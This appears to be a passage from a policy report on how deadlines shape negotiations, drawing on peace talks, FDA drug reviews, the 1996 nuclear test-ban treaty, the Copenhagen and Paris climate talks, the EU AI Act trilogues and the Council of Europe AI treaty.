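In the main analysis of durability, which covers 61 episodes, one of the combinations of conditions that went with lasting agreements included low time pressure, and none included high time pressure. This weakly supports Pinfari's conclusion that low pressure is better for durability. Low pressure appeared only together with low conflict intensity, and that combination had a consistency of 0.80 out of 1. Other combinations, none of which involved time pressure, accounted for nearly all of the durable agreements that this one did.

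Pinfari also looked separately at 43 episodes in which both sides were stuck in a conflict that was hurting them. Low time pressure was associated with durable agreements when the talks involved many issues or when each side had trouble making decisions. This fits the laboratory evidence about complexity. In a simpler version of the analysis, though, durable agreements were associated only with the measures of complexity, not with time pressure. Pinfari concludes that time pressure mattered less than the other conditions in these models.

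### Whether mediators set deadlines in the hardest conflicts

If deadlines look harmful only because mediators save them for the most stubborn parties, the link between deadlines and short-lived agreements should weaken or disappear when we compare conflicts of similar intensity.

In the main analysis, the advantage of low time pressure appeared in the milder conflicts. Pinfari also examined 20 episodes in intense conflicts where the sides were stuck and outsiders were heavily involved. Three combinations of conditions were associated with durable agreements in these episodes, and two of them included artificial deadlines. Twenty episodes are too few to show that deadlines help in severe conflicts, and Pinfari warns against reading much into this result. But the result fits poorly with the idea that deadlines generally make agreements fragile.

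Following a single conflict is another check, because many of the difficulties stay the same from one negotiation to the next. These are Pinfari's scores for six agreements on Bougainville. "Stalemate" measures how far both sides were stuck and suffering.

| Agreement | Practical deadlines | Artificial deadlines | Stalemate | Durability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceasefire, 1990 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
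| Honiara Declaration, 1991 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Honiara Commitments to Peace, 1994 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Burnham Truce, 1997 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Lincoln Agreement, 1998 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Bougainville Peace Agreement, 2001 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The 1990 ceasefire had no deadline and did badly, while the Lincoln Agreement had the most time pressure of the six and received the top score for durability. The stalemate scores match durability much more closely than either kind of deadline does. This match may be exaggerated, because Pinfari scored the stalemates knowing how the talks had turned out and accepts that this could have influenced the results.

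Selection therefore probably explains some of the apparent harm from deadlines, and perhaps most of it. Even so, extra time probably helped at Burnham. The rebels had split into factions, and in 1991 commanders on the ground had rejected what one of their leaders signed. In 1997 New Zealand brought the parties together without setting a time limit, and the factions agreed among themselves before they met the government. Pinfari found a similar sequence in the Casamance region of Senegal, where most of the rebel groups met and coordinated their position before the 2004 peace agreement.

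Both conflicts had also changed in other ways, so time alone didn't produce these agreements. But the mechanism makes sense and fits Mosterd and Rutte's finding about negotiators with constituents. An agreement is unlikely to last if the people who have to carry it out never accepted it. A government whose defence and trade ministries disagree about AI, or a bloc of states that negotiates together, may need time for the same reason.

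### Dayton and Camp David

Pinfari's other case studies are two summits at which American mediators put the parties under heavy time pressure. In November 1995 they brought the presidents of Serbia, Croatia and Bosnia to an air base near Dayton, Ohio, to end the war in Bosnia. In July 2000 President Bill Clinton brought the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Barak, and the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, to the presidential retreat at Camp David. Both times the mediators kept the press out and told the parties that this was their last chance for a comprehensive deal with American help. The Dayton talks ended the war, but the Camp David talks produced no agreement.

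The two summits differed in how much the parties still had to settle when time grew short. At Dayton, Serbia and Croatia settled their dispute over the region of Eastern Slavonia by the tenth day. By the seventeenth day, the parties had completed five of the treaty's eleven annexes and made good progress on several others. The mediators applied the most pressure over the last weekend, when the main issue left was the boundary between the two halves of Bosnia.

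At Camp David, the Palestinians refused to move on to easier subjects, such as water and the economy, before resolving at least some of the central ones. The delegations worked on Jerusalem, refugees, borders and security in parallel. By the last day they had settled none of them, so they had to negotiate the whole dispute at once under time pressure.

Pinfari concludes that time pressure works best when there are only a few, well-defined issues, and that a mediator can make a complex negotiation suitable for it by resolving most of the issues first. This is sensible advice, but two summits are too few to prove it. NATO had intervened militarily in Bosnia that summer, and the Serbian side had few alternatives to a deal. Pinfari acknowledges that the different military situations alone could explain why one summit succeeded and the other failed.

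Dayton also offers a rare look at how people behave under this kind of pressure. On the nineteenth day, the Bosnian prime minister, Haris Silajdžić, agreed to exchange land with the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević. The Croatians rejected the exchange, and the Bosnian president then withdrew his support. It could still have been a useful step, since it showed that Serbs and Bosnians could trade territory, but Silajdžić threw down his papers and stormed out. The other delegations made most of the remaining decisions without the Bosnians.

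Milošević coped much better. On the final morning, the negotiators tried three ways of deciding the future of the town of Brčko in about an hour, and found one that all three presidents would accept. Carnevale and Lawler had argued that time pressure discourages this sort of trial and error. Pinfari thinks their experiment exaggerates the problem, because its five-minute limit is far shorter than the time diplomats have even at the end of a summit. The Bosnians' difficulties were closer to what psychologists would predict. Their delegation was divided, and the future of their country depended on the result.

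### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Peace agreements are few and differ in many ways at once. Drug approvals are more numerous, and researchers can often see years later which decisions turned out badly. Like a negotiator, a drug regulator has to make a complex decision by a certain date, though it isn't bargaining with an opponent.

The US Congress introduced deadlines for drug reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1992. In 1997 it shortened the limit for standard reviews to 10 months and kept the 6-month limit for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, from KFF Health News.

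Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, studied how the FDA's review deadlines affected drug safety with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they used the approval times of all the new types of drug that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that many approvals came just before the deadline. The FDA had no counterpart to hide its intentions from, so agreements that bunch before a deadline aren't necessarily a sign of strategic delay, and some negotiators may just be finishing late.

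The drugs approved just before the deadline had more problems later. Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008) quotes Carpenter's figures:

- They were two to three times as likely to leave the market for safety reasons.
- They were two to seven times as likely to receive an additional "black box" warning on the label.
- They were twice as likely to undergo changes in how they were manufactured.
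- Their makers were two to seven times as likely to discontinue them because of weak demand.

Haste is one possible explanation. A reviewer with a few days left may approve a drug that another month of questions would have held back. But reviewers probably also approve the straightforward drugs early, which leaves the doubtful ones for the end. The figure on weak demand points towards this second explanation, because a rushed review is an unlikely reason for doctors not to want a drug. If the drugs approved at the last minute were less promising to begin with, some of their safety problems would have appeared under any timetable. The FDA itself disputed the study and was preparing a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*

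This is the same problem as with the peace talks, except that the difficult drugs may end up close to the deadline without anyone choosing to put them there. The same probably happens with treaty clauses, because negotiators tend to agree on the easy ones first. A clause agreed on the last night of a conference may therefore cause trouble later because its subject was always difficult, and more time wouldn't necessarily have made it better.

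In a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his colleagues argue that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep FDA reviews equally efficient without the added risk to safety. The equivalent in treaty talks would be to pay for more experts and more meeting days before the deadline, which governments could do without moving the date.

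## What treaty negotiators dropped or postponed to finish on time

Negotiators who still disagree as the deadline approaches can remove the disputed point from the text or word it vaguely enough for both sides to accept. They can also leave it to a later meeting, or agree to it on a condition that may never be met.

Diplomats used all four methods when negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. The examples come from *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a campaigner who reported on the talks from Geneva.

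- They left out India's demand for a timetable for nuclear disarmament, along with a German and Swedish proposal to ban preparations for a test.
- They blurred the treaty's purpose. Non-aligned states wanted it to say that the ban should end the improvement of nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers accepted only a preamble that mentions "constraining" such improvement as a consequence of the ban.
- They postponed a dispute over peaceful explosions, which China wanted to allow. The treaty bans them but lets a future review conference permit them by consensus, so any one member could refuse.
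- They made the whole treaty conditional. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and after thirty years nine of them still haven't.

In the autonomous weapons talks, the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" was vague wording of the same kind.

### How 1996 became the date

The US Congress set the deadline for a nuclear test ban. A law it passed in 1992 suspended US nuclear testing and then allowed at most 15 more tests, all for safety and reliability. The law also required the administration to complete a test ban by 30 September 1996, according to a US negotiator's recollections published by ADST (2016), an archive of diplomatic oral history. After that date, the United States would stop testing unless another country tested.

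Other governments adopted the date for their own reasons. China promised in October 1993 to accept a treaty "no later than 1996", and its delegates often said this also meant no earlier than 1996. The conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 used the same phrase. That December, the UN General Assembly asked for a text ready to sign by the start of its next session, in September 1996.

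Some delegations had wanted to finish much sooner. In 1994 the chair, Mexico's Miguel Marín Bosch, prepared a clean draft to force delegations to choose between the main options. France wanted to delay any big decision until after its election in May 1995, and its ambassador threatened to leave the talks if Marín Bosch presented the draft. He gave up on presenting it, and the delegations got a 93-page compendium of rival proposals instead.

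The 1996 deadline put unequal pressure on the parties. American weapons scientists were going to have to stop testing anyway, so the United States had little to gain from delay. India could keep its nuclear options open by staying out, whether the others finished in 1996 or not.

The date also left time for more testing. France resumed testing in September 1995 and ended in January 1996. China conducted its last test on 29 July 1996, the day the final round of talks began, and announced that it would stop testing from the next day. A treaty that restricted large AI training runs from a known date might prompt a similar rush to finish runs before that date.

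### The clause that delegates left until last

The negotiations began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. For about two and a half years, the delegates did little about the conditions for the treaty to enter into force. They expected these to be easy to settle. The Chemical Weapons Convention, finished shortly before, had required only that any 65 states ratify it.

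The clause on when the treaty would take effect turned out to be the hardest. Britain, Russia and China insisted that it shouldn't take effect without India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear capabilities and had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most other delegations wanted a more flexible condition, but they were slow to organise.

The chair in 1996, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, presented a complete draft on 28 May. He feared that Russia and China would reject any text without a strict clause, so he required ratification by every state that hosted certain monitoring facilities, 37 in all. He later said he had meant this as a placeholder, but Russia declared itself satisfied and called the clause final, and China and Pakistan quickly endorsed it. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring network.

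On 20 June Ramaker proposed a fallback. If the strict condition had not been met after five years, 75 ratifications would normally be enough. Any state that had ratified could ask for a conference, which could bring the treaty into effect by a two-thirds majority. Britain, Russia, China and Pakistan rejected the proposal. On the same day India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that her country would not accept any wording that affected its right to decide for itself.

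Ramaker had announced that he would conclude the negotiations by 28 June, and about 20 delegations added to the pressure by declaring that they were committed to that date. At a crowded meeting on 26 June, the British ambassador reportedly told India that it was "wriggling on the end of a hook". Two days later Ramaker presented the final clause. It listed 44 states that were taking part in the Conference and, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, had nuclear power or research reactors.

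President Clinton discussed the clause with the British prime minister, John Major, at a summit in Lyon that week. The British government then told its ambassador to be more flexible, but too late to change the outcome.

Johnson concludes that the hurry to meet the September deadline was the clause's main justification. That seems partly right, but the strict demands came before the hurry. Britain and Russia had wanted to bind India, Israel and Pakistan since early in the talks. The deadline mattered because the majority started looking for an alternative late.

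The negotiators also had three months left before the date set by Congress, and in August they reopened the text to meet a Chinese objection about inspections. The United States had decided not to reopen the entry-into-force clause because it feared that the whole treaty might collapse. Johnson thinks that Britain, Russia and China would not have rejected the treaty over a somewhat looser clause. The Americans didn't know that, and perhaps nobody could have known without testing it.

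### Getting around India's veto

In January India had tabled three papers linking the treaty's entry into force to a timetable for nuclear disarmament, the Acronym Institute reported at the time. India argued that a test ban would freeze nuclear weapons at different levels and so preserve the advantage of the countries that had already tested most. The five declared nuclear powers would not accept a timetable. In August India proposed a simpler entry-into-force clause, requiring ratification by any 65 states, and warned that it would block the treaty if its own ratification was still required.

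It then did so. With Iran's support, it also refused to let the Conference send the UN a report on the negotiations, even though the report did not contain the treaty.

Supporters of the treaty found a way around the consensus rule. On 22 August the Belgian ambassador, in the middle of a speech thanking his colleagues, asked for the draft to be issued as an official document. The president of the Conference recorded the decision before anyone objected. Hours later Australia asked the General Assembly, which can decide by vote, to take up the text. According to the UN Secretariat's *Implementation of the tenth preambular paragraph* (2000), 127 countries sponsored the Australian resolution, and the Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

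Governments began signing on 24 September, six days before the date in the American law. Iran signed within a week.

After the vote, India could no longer block the text, but it was on the list of 44 and so could still keep the treaty from becoming law. Ghose told the Assembly that as long as the clause remained, the treaty would "never enter into force".

### Thirty years without entering into force

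So far she has been right. By August 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to Floyd (2026), who heads the organisation set up to carry it out. But only 35 of the 44 named states have ratified. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not, according to the organisation's report on its latest conference (CTBTO (2025)).

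India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999 and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Because nine required ratifications are still missing, no single government can bring the treaty into force, which makes it easy for each of them to wait.

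The choice of clause in 1996 made a large difference. The table applies some of the alternatives to today's ratifications.

| Condition for the treaty to take effect | Who proposed it | In force today? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any 60 states ratify | Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| Any 65 states ratify | India, August 1996 | Yes |
| The strict list, or at least 75 ratifications after about five and a half years | Ramaker, June 1996 | Almost certainly |
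| 40 states ratify, including the five declared nuclear powers | Sweden, 1993 | No |
| All 44 named states ratify | The final text | No |

India's own proposal would therefore have brought the treaty into force without India. Under the Swedish version, which was close to what the United States wanted, the treaty would not have taken effect, because the United States and China never ratified it. The comparison isn't perfect, since some governments may have found it easier to ratify a treaty that wasn't about to take effect. A looser clause would not have bound the states that stayed out, but its main benefit would have been a permanent organisation with the power to inspect suspicious sites in member countries.

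The treaty has still achieved a lot. Countries conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, and fewer than a dozen since. The signatories also went ahead with the monitoring network, which now has 308 certified facilities. Its designers wanted it to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, but it can now detect explosions half that size. Floyd (2026) writes in *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future* that the network detected every test North Korea declared, including the smallest.

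All five declared nuclear powers had stopped testing before the treaty opened for signature, including Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, so the treaty can't explain the whole decline in testing. But none of the five has openly resumed, and India and Pakistan have announced no tests since 1998. Under general treaty law, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect. Governments that might have tested also had to consider a near-universal treaty against testing and a monitoring network likely to detect it.

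That restraint is now under strain. In October 2025 President Trump said that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary denied that any were planned, and by September 2026 none had taken place. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The network can't reliably detect tests below 500 tonnes. An inspection might settle some of these disputes, but the organisation can't carry one out until the treaty is in force.

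### Copenhagen and Paris

Climate talks allow a closer comparison because governments have tried more than once to conclude a global agreement by a fixed date. The talks at Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015 took place under the same UN convention, whose members have never agreed on a voting rule and so decide by consensus. The Bali conference in 2007 set the deadline for Copenhagen, and the Durban conference in 2011 set the one for Paris.

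The delegates reached Copenhagen with long texts from two working groups and no agreement on how to combine them. On the second day, *The Guardian* published a leaked draft that the Danish hosts had shared with only a few governments, and many developing countries were furious. More than 100 leaders arrived for the end of the conference, when most disputes were still open.

On the last day a group of fewer than 30 countries drafted a new document, the Copenhagen Accord. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final points among themselves. The twelve-paragraph accord recognised the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and promised poorer countries climate finance that would reach $100 billion a year by 2020. But the leaders had removed a target of halving global emissions by 2050, and the tables for national targets were blank, for governments to fill in by 31 January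 2010.

Several governments, including Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu and Venezuela, then objected to a text they had not helped write, so the conference could only "take note" of it.

Much of the work for Paris took place before the conference opened. In February 2015 the governments accepted a single negotiating text that included everyone's proposals, so nobody could say that the hosts had written it in secret. The governments hadn't agreed on its content, and the draft that ministers received midway through the conference still ran to nearly 50 pages, with hundreds of disputed passages in brackets.

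Governments had also agreed in 2013 to file national pledges before the conference. The United States and China announced their main targets together in November 2014, and about 180 countries had filed pledges by the time the conference began. Governments then had much less reason to hide their positions until the last night, because most had already published their targets and could see roughly what the others would do.

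The negotiators' most important decision was to keep the targets out of the binding text. The Paris Agreement requires each country to prepare a pledge, publish it and update it every five years, but not to achieve it. A binding target would probably have needed approval from the US Senate, which it had almost no chance of getting. On the final day, the American delegation noticed that one sentence used "shall" in saying that developed countries would take the lead with economy-wide targets. An official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement that evening, 12 December, one day late.

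The preparation can explain only part of the difference. Solar and wind power had become much cheaper, and relations between Washington and Beijing on climate had improved. The negotiators could also learn from Copenhagen's failure, and they took from its accord the idea that countries should set their own targets. Still, the preparation dealt directly with things that had gone wrong in 2009, and it resembled what the mediators did at Dayton.

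### Which agreements were better

Paris did best at getting the parties to agree. The test ban succeeded only after its supporters moved it to a body that could vote, and Copenhagen ended in an impasse but still produced a usable document.

The test ban has the strongest terms of the three. It bans nuclear explosions of any size, which had looked impossible in 1994, when four of the five nuclear powers were discussing exemptions for small ones. Paris covers nearly every country but demands much less of them. Governments noted "with concern" in the accompanying decision that their pledges would leave emissions at about 55 billion tonnes in 2030. Keeping warming below 2°C would require about 40 billion.

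The most powerful countries did well out of both treaties. Under the test ban, the nuclear powers kept their weapons and could still maintain them with computer simulations that few other countries could match. India's objection to this was fair, even if India was also protecting its own nuclear programme. Other countries gained equal access to the monitoring data and, more importantly, a world with much less testing. In Paris, the large emitters kept control of their own targets. Countries already suffering from climate change got an article on loss and damage, but the accompanying decision rules out using it as a basis for liability or compensation.

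Durability is harder to judge. The test ban has shaped behaviour for thirty years without becoming law. The Paris Agreement became law in less than a year because it needed only 55 countries, of any identity, that together produced at least 55% of emissions. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and the agreement stayed in force for everyone else. If Paris had required specific countries to ratify it, as the test ban does, a single large emitter could have prevented it from taking effect.

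### Whether the gaps get filled

The case for accepting a thin agreement on time is that the chance of a fuller one may not last. In 1996 all five declared nuclear powers were ready to sign a test ban. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The Conference on Disarmament has not produced a treaty since. If the negotiators had spent 1997 improving the entry-into-force clause, they might have ended up with a better text that nobody signed and no monitoring network.

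Negotiators tend to overestimate how soon anyone will return to what they left out. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Leaving out underground tests made agreement possible, but a treaty banning them took another 33 years, and most of the world's nuclear tests took place in the meantime. The 1963 treaty had reduced radioactive fallout, the public's main worry, so there was probably less pressure to ban the remaining tests.

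The 1996 clause is even harder to repair. Members can amend the treaty only after it has entered into force, so they can't use an amendment to remove the condition that keeps it out of force. The treaty provides for conferences to speed up ratification, the fourteenth of which took place in September 2025, but these conferences can't waive the condition.

How easily a gap in a treaty can be filled later seems to depend heavily on how many governments must agree. A country can strengthen its Paris pledge without asking anyone. Rules postponed to a later meeting that decides by consensus take longer to settle, because the same opponents will be there. The Paris rules for trading emission cuts between countries took until 2021, with some details left until 2024, and the 2025 Pandemic Agreement left its most disputed annex to further talks. Requiring every state on a list to ratify is the worst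 of these arrangements, since each of them can hold up the treaty for as long as it likes.

Negotiators of an AI treaty will probably face the same temptation. Many governments would hesitate to restrict their own developers unless the treaty also bound the United States and China, but requiring both to ratify before the treaty took effect would let either one block it for everyone. Diplomats facing a similar problem in 1996 suggested that a government worried about a rival could make only its own membership conditional on that rival's ratification. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons from Latin America took a related approach. It set strict conditions for taking effect, but each country could waive them for itself and start without waiting for its neighbours.

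## How deadlines shaped the EU AI Act and the first AI treaty

Negotiators have written two binding sets of AI rules against a deadline, the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty called the Framework Convention on AI. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Lawmakers reached the main deal on the Act in December 2023, and diplomats finished the text of the treaty three months later.

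### Why lawmakers wanted a deal by December

An EU law like the AI Act needs approval from the European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where the member governments vote. The European Commission drafts the law and helps the other two find a compromise. The three negotiate the final version in closed meetings called trilogues, which began for the AI Act in June 2023.

The natural deadline was the European election of June 2024. The outgoing Parliament would hold its last session in late April, and lawyers and translators needed weeks before then to prepare the text in 24 languages. Negotiators therefore had to reach a deal around the turn of the year. Spain chaired the Council until 31 December 2023 and wanted to finish before handing over to Belgium. All sides were under pressure because they had no time to organise another trilogue that year, according to the German Marshall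 Fund's *A Deal on the EU’s AI Act*. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* warned that failure could delay the law by at least another year.

Two disputes stood in the way of an agreement. One was over general-purpose models, which most people in the talks called foundation models. Parliament wanted binding rules for them, while France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first. The Council decides by a weighted majority, so no single government could block the Act, but these three had nearly half of the EU's population and needed only one more country to block it. The other dispute was over police use of live facial recognition in public places.

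### Three days of talks

The last trilogue began on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December. The Council and Parliament had both announced press conferences for early the next morning, and the Council's website briefly and wrongly reported that they had reached a deal, according to IAPP.

The negotiators worked through the night and stopped on Thursday after 22 hours. *22 hours not enough* (Baccini, 2023) reported that they had agreed in principle on foundation models but were stuck on police use of AI. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, spoke of "lots of progress", and the negotiators arranged to meet again at nine the next morning (Euronews, 2023).

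Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* describes the provisional agreement on models, which was close to the Commission's proposed compromise. Developers of all foundation models would have some basic duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data. Developers of the riskier models would also have to evaluate the models, protect them against cyberattacks, report their energy use and monitor systemic risks. The agreement included the codes that France, Germany and Italy wanted, but as an addition to the rules.

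On Friday the negotiators alternated between technical meetings and studying proposals in separate rooms. By early evening, after about ten more hours, they were still divided over facial recognition. They announced a deal late that night. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) put the total length of the talks at 36 hours, while Breton (2023), in *The European AI Act is here!*, put it at 37.

The original deadline was Wednesday, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023). The deadline was artificial, and the negotiators suffered little more than lost sleep and some embarrassment over the press conferences when they missed it. It may still have helped, since they settled the dispute over models in the session they had expected to be the last, which left Friday mainly for police powers.

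### The trade over facial recognition

In June 2023 Parliament had voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, while the governments wanted exceptions for the police. Agence Europe reported that on the last day the Council was prepared to accept a longer list of banned uses of AI, but wanted to concede as little as possible on bans that affected security.

The final deal lets police use live facial recognition to search for victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious cases. They normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. Parliament got several bans in return. JD Supra's *EU AI Act Agreed* lists a ban on indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and another on using biometric data to sort people by characteristics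 such as race or political belief.

This partly resembles the earlier example of inspections and export rules, where each side wins on the issue it values more. But many members of Parliament cared a great deal about facial recognition too. Ella Jakubowska of the campaign group European Digital Rights complained that the EU had taken steps to "legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc", according to Sawt Beirut's *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal*.

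Parliament's concession probably had more to do with what would happen without a deal than with tiredness. Without an Act, police could have gone on using live facial recognition wherever existing law allowed it, so on this issue the governments had less to lose than Parliament did if the talks failed. The Commission's 2021 proposal also already contained three very similar exceptions, so nobody had to invent them on the last night.

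### What the Act settled and what it left to others

The lawmakers announced their deal before they had a finished text. Akin Gump's *EU Agrees on AI Act Following Marathon Trilogue Negotiations* (2023) noted that officials still had to draft the provisions and technical details. They spent several weeks on this before the governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved it on 13 March.

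Even the finished Act leaves many decisions to other people.

| Subject | What the Act itself lays down | What it leaves for later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | The list of bans, and the exceptions for the police | Commission guidelines on what the bans cover; national laws on whether the police may use the exceptions |
| High-risk systems | The areas covered, such as hiring and policing, and general duties such as human oversight | Technical standards that spell out the duties; Commission guidelines on which systems count; Commission decisions that change the list of uses |
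| General-purpose models | Basic duties for most developers, and more for those with the most powerful models | A code of practice on how to carry out the duties; Commission decisions that adjust the computing-power threshold for the most powerful models |
| Fines | Upper limits, the highest being €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is larger | National rules on most penalties, within those limits |

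Haste only partly explains why the AI Act leaves technical detail to standards bodies. EU product laws have done this since the 1980s, and the Commission planned to do the same with AI from the start. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission asked the standards bodies to begin work on high-risk systems in May 2023, before the trilogues started. More time in December would hardly have changed that arrangement. However, the standards were so late that lawmakers have since postponed the rules that depend on them.

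The code of practice was more a product of the December negotiation. It gave France, Germany and Italy part of what they wanted, and it meant lawmakers did not have to write detailed duties for a technology most of them had been thinking about for only a year. A code is also easier to update than a law, which helps when models keep changing.

Under the Act, a company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties, but following the code doesn't give a company that presumption. By October 2026 the Commission had still not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models, so their developers had only the code to follow.

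### Whether the Act needed more time

Business groups thought lawmakers had rushed the rules on models. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who led the trade association DigitalEurope, said the "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had overturned an approach based on how people use AI. She was partly right about the timing. Parliament had voted for such rules in June, so companies had known for six months that they might be coming, but negotiators worked out the final version in the last few weeks of talks. With another six months, they could have consulted more widely and left fewer questions to the code.

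If the December 2023 talks had failed, the negotiators could have tried again in January, but they probably had only about a month to spare. Parliament needed about three months to get from the December deal to a vote, and its last session before the election was in April. After the election, new negotiators would have had to take over the Act, and the next Commission didn't take office until December 2024.

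A deal reached after December would probably have had weaker rules on models. Within days of the agreement, President Emmanuel Macron of France complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France and Germany hesitated for weeks before accepting the final text. Anyone who wanted strict rules therefore had good reason to take the December deal.

In 2026 the new Parliament and the governments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which suggests that they would have written lighter ones themselves. But the same amendment also banned more uses of AI. If the December talks had collapsed, the EU might well have ended up with a similar list of bans a year or two later, but with much lighter requirements for companies on high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

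### The treaty waits for the Act

The Council of Europe's treaty had an artificial deadline from the beginning. Its member governments created a Committee on AI in January 2022 and asked it to produce a legal instrument by 15 November 2023, according to the committee's mandate, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (Council of Europe, 2021). The committee had more than 22 months, but the mandate provided for only 21 days of full committee meetings in those two years, and one and a half secretariat posts.

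The treaty's negotiators lost much of the first year because of the AI Act. The Commission negotiated for the EU's members and didn't want a treaty that conflicted with its own unfinished law. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, which draws partly on seven interviews, some with negotiators, Hoxtell (2025) reports that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they got a formal mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023, about half a year before the treaty was due.

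The governments then gave the committee until 30 April 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023). This extension of five and a half months roughly made up for the time lost to the Commission's delay.

The new date was also tied to the organisation's 75th anniversary in early May 2024, when it wanted its ministers to adopt the treaty. The Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting* (2024) records how officials used the anniversary to press delegates in January. One of the organisation's directors told them they had to finish at their next meeting, in March. The chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, asked them to stop making new proposals and leave the settled passages alone.

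The chair had hoped for more discipline, but at the same meeting the delegates raised 18 sets of issues, including whether governments must "ensure" certain protections or only "seek to ensure" them. They also still disagreed about whether the treaty should cover companies and national security. They nevertheless finished on 14 March, according to CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May, shortly after the anniversary, and governments began signing it on 5 September.

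An anniversary is in theory a weak deadline, because nobody loses much if the treaty is late. It may have worked here because most of the governments already wanted a treaty and disagreed mainly about its scope. The autonomous weapons talks have lacked that level of agreement.

### Companies and national security

The most contentious question was whether the treaty should require governments to regulate private companies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. The United States insisted from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public authorities and the companies working for them, because Congress had given the administration no wider powers over AI. Canada, Japan and Britain sided with the United States.

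The United States was an observer without a vote, but it got most of what it wanted because the members wanted its signature. The final text requires every government to address the risks from private companies' use of AI, either by applying the treaty's obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each government must declare which it has chosen.

Declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that governments have used this freedom differently. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through the AI Act, so its companies should have few new duties.

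The American and European positions were reversed on national security, which American officials wanted the treaty to cover. They argued that governments that abuse human rights could then join only by accepting limits on their security services. But the EU's governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act and didn't authorise the Commission to include it in the treaty. The treaty therefore exempts national security activities, on the understanding that governments conduct them in line with international law, including human rights law.

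Campaigners objected to both outcomes. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated decisions, warned that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal", as Hoxtell reports.

### One ratification in two years

The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. No particular country has to ratify it, so no single country can hold it up, unlike the nuclear test ban treaty, which still needs ratification from nine specific countries.

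The treaty has not met even this modest condition. In late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament had voted for it by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU's ratification counts as one, although the EU has 27 members, and it doesn't count towards the required three Council of Europe member states. The treaty therefore needs at least four more ratifications.

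Governments have no deadline for ratifying the Council of Europe's AI treaty, although the negotiators had one for finishing the text. Switzerland, which provided the chair for the negotiations, expected to start consulting the public on the necessary legal changes only by the end of 2026, according to CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify the treaty under President Trump.

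### Whether more time would have made the treaty stronger

The treaty's two main gaps, on companies and security, don't look like the result of haste, although Hoxtell describes it as "negotiated under time pressure". The Americans had announced their position on companies at the beginning, and would have needed a new law from Congress to change it. Congress has still not passed a general law on AI. The European governments saw security as a national matter under the EU's founding treaties, and another year of talks would not have changed that.

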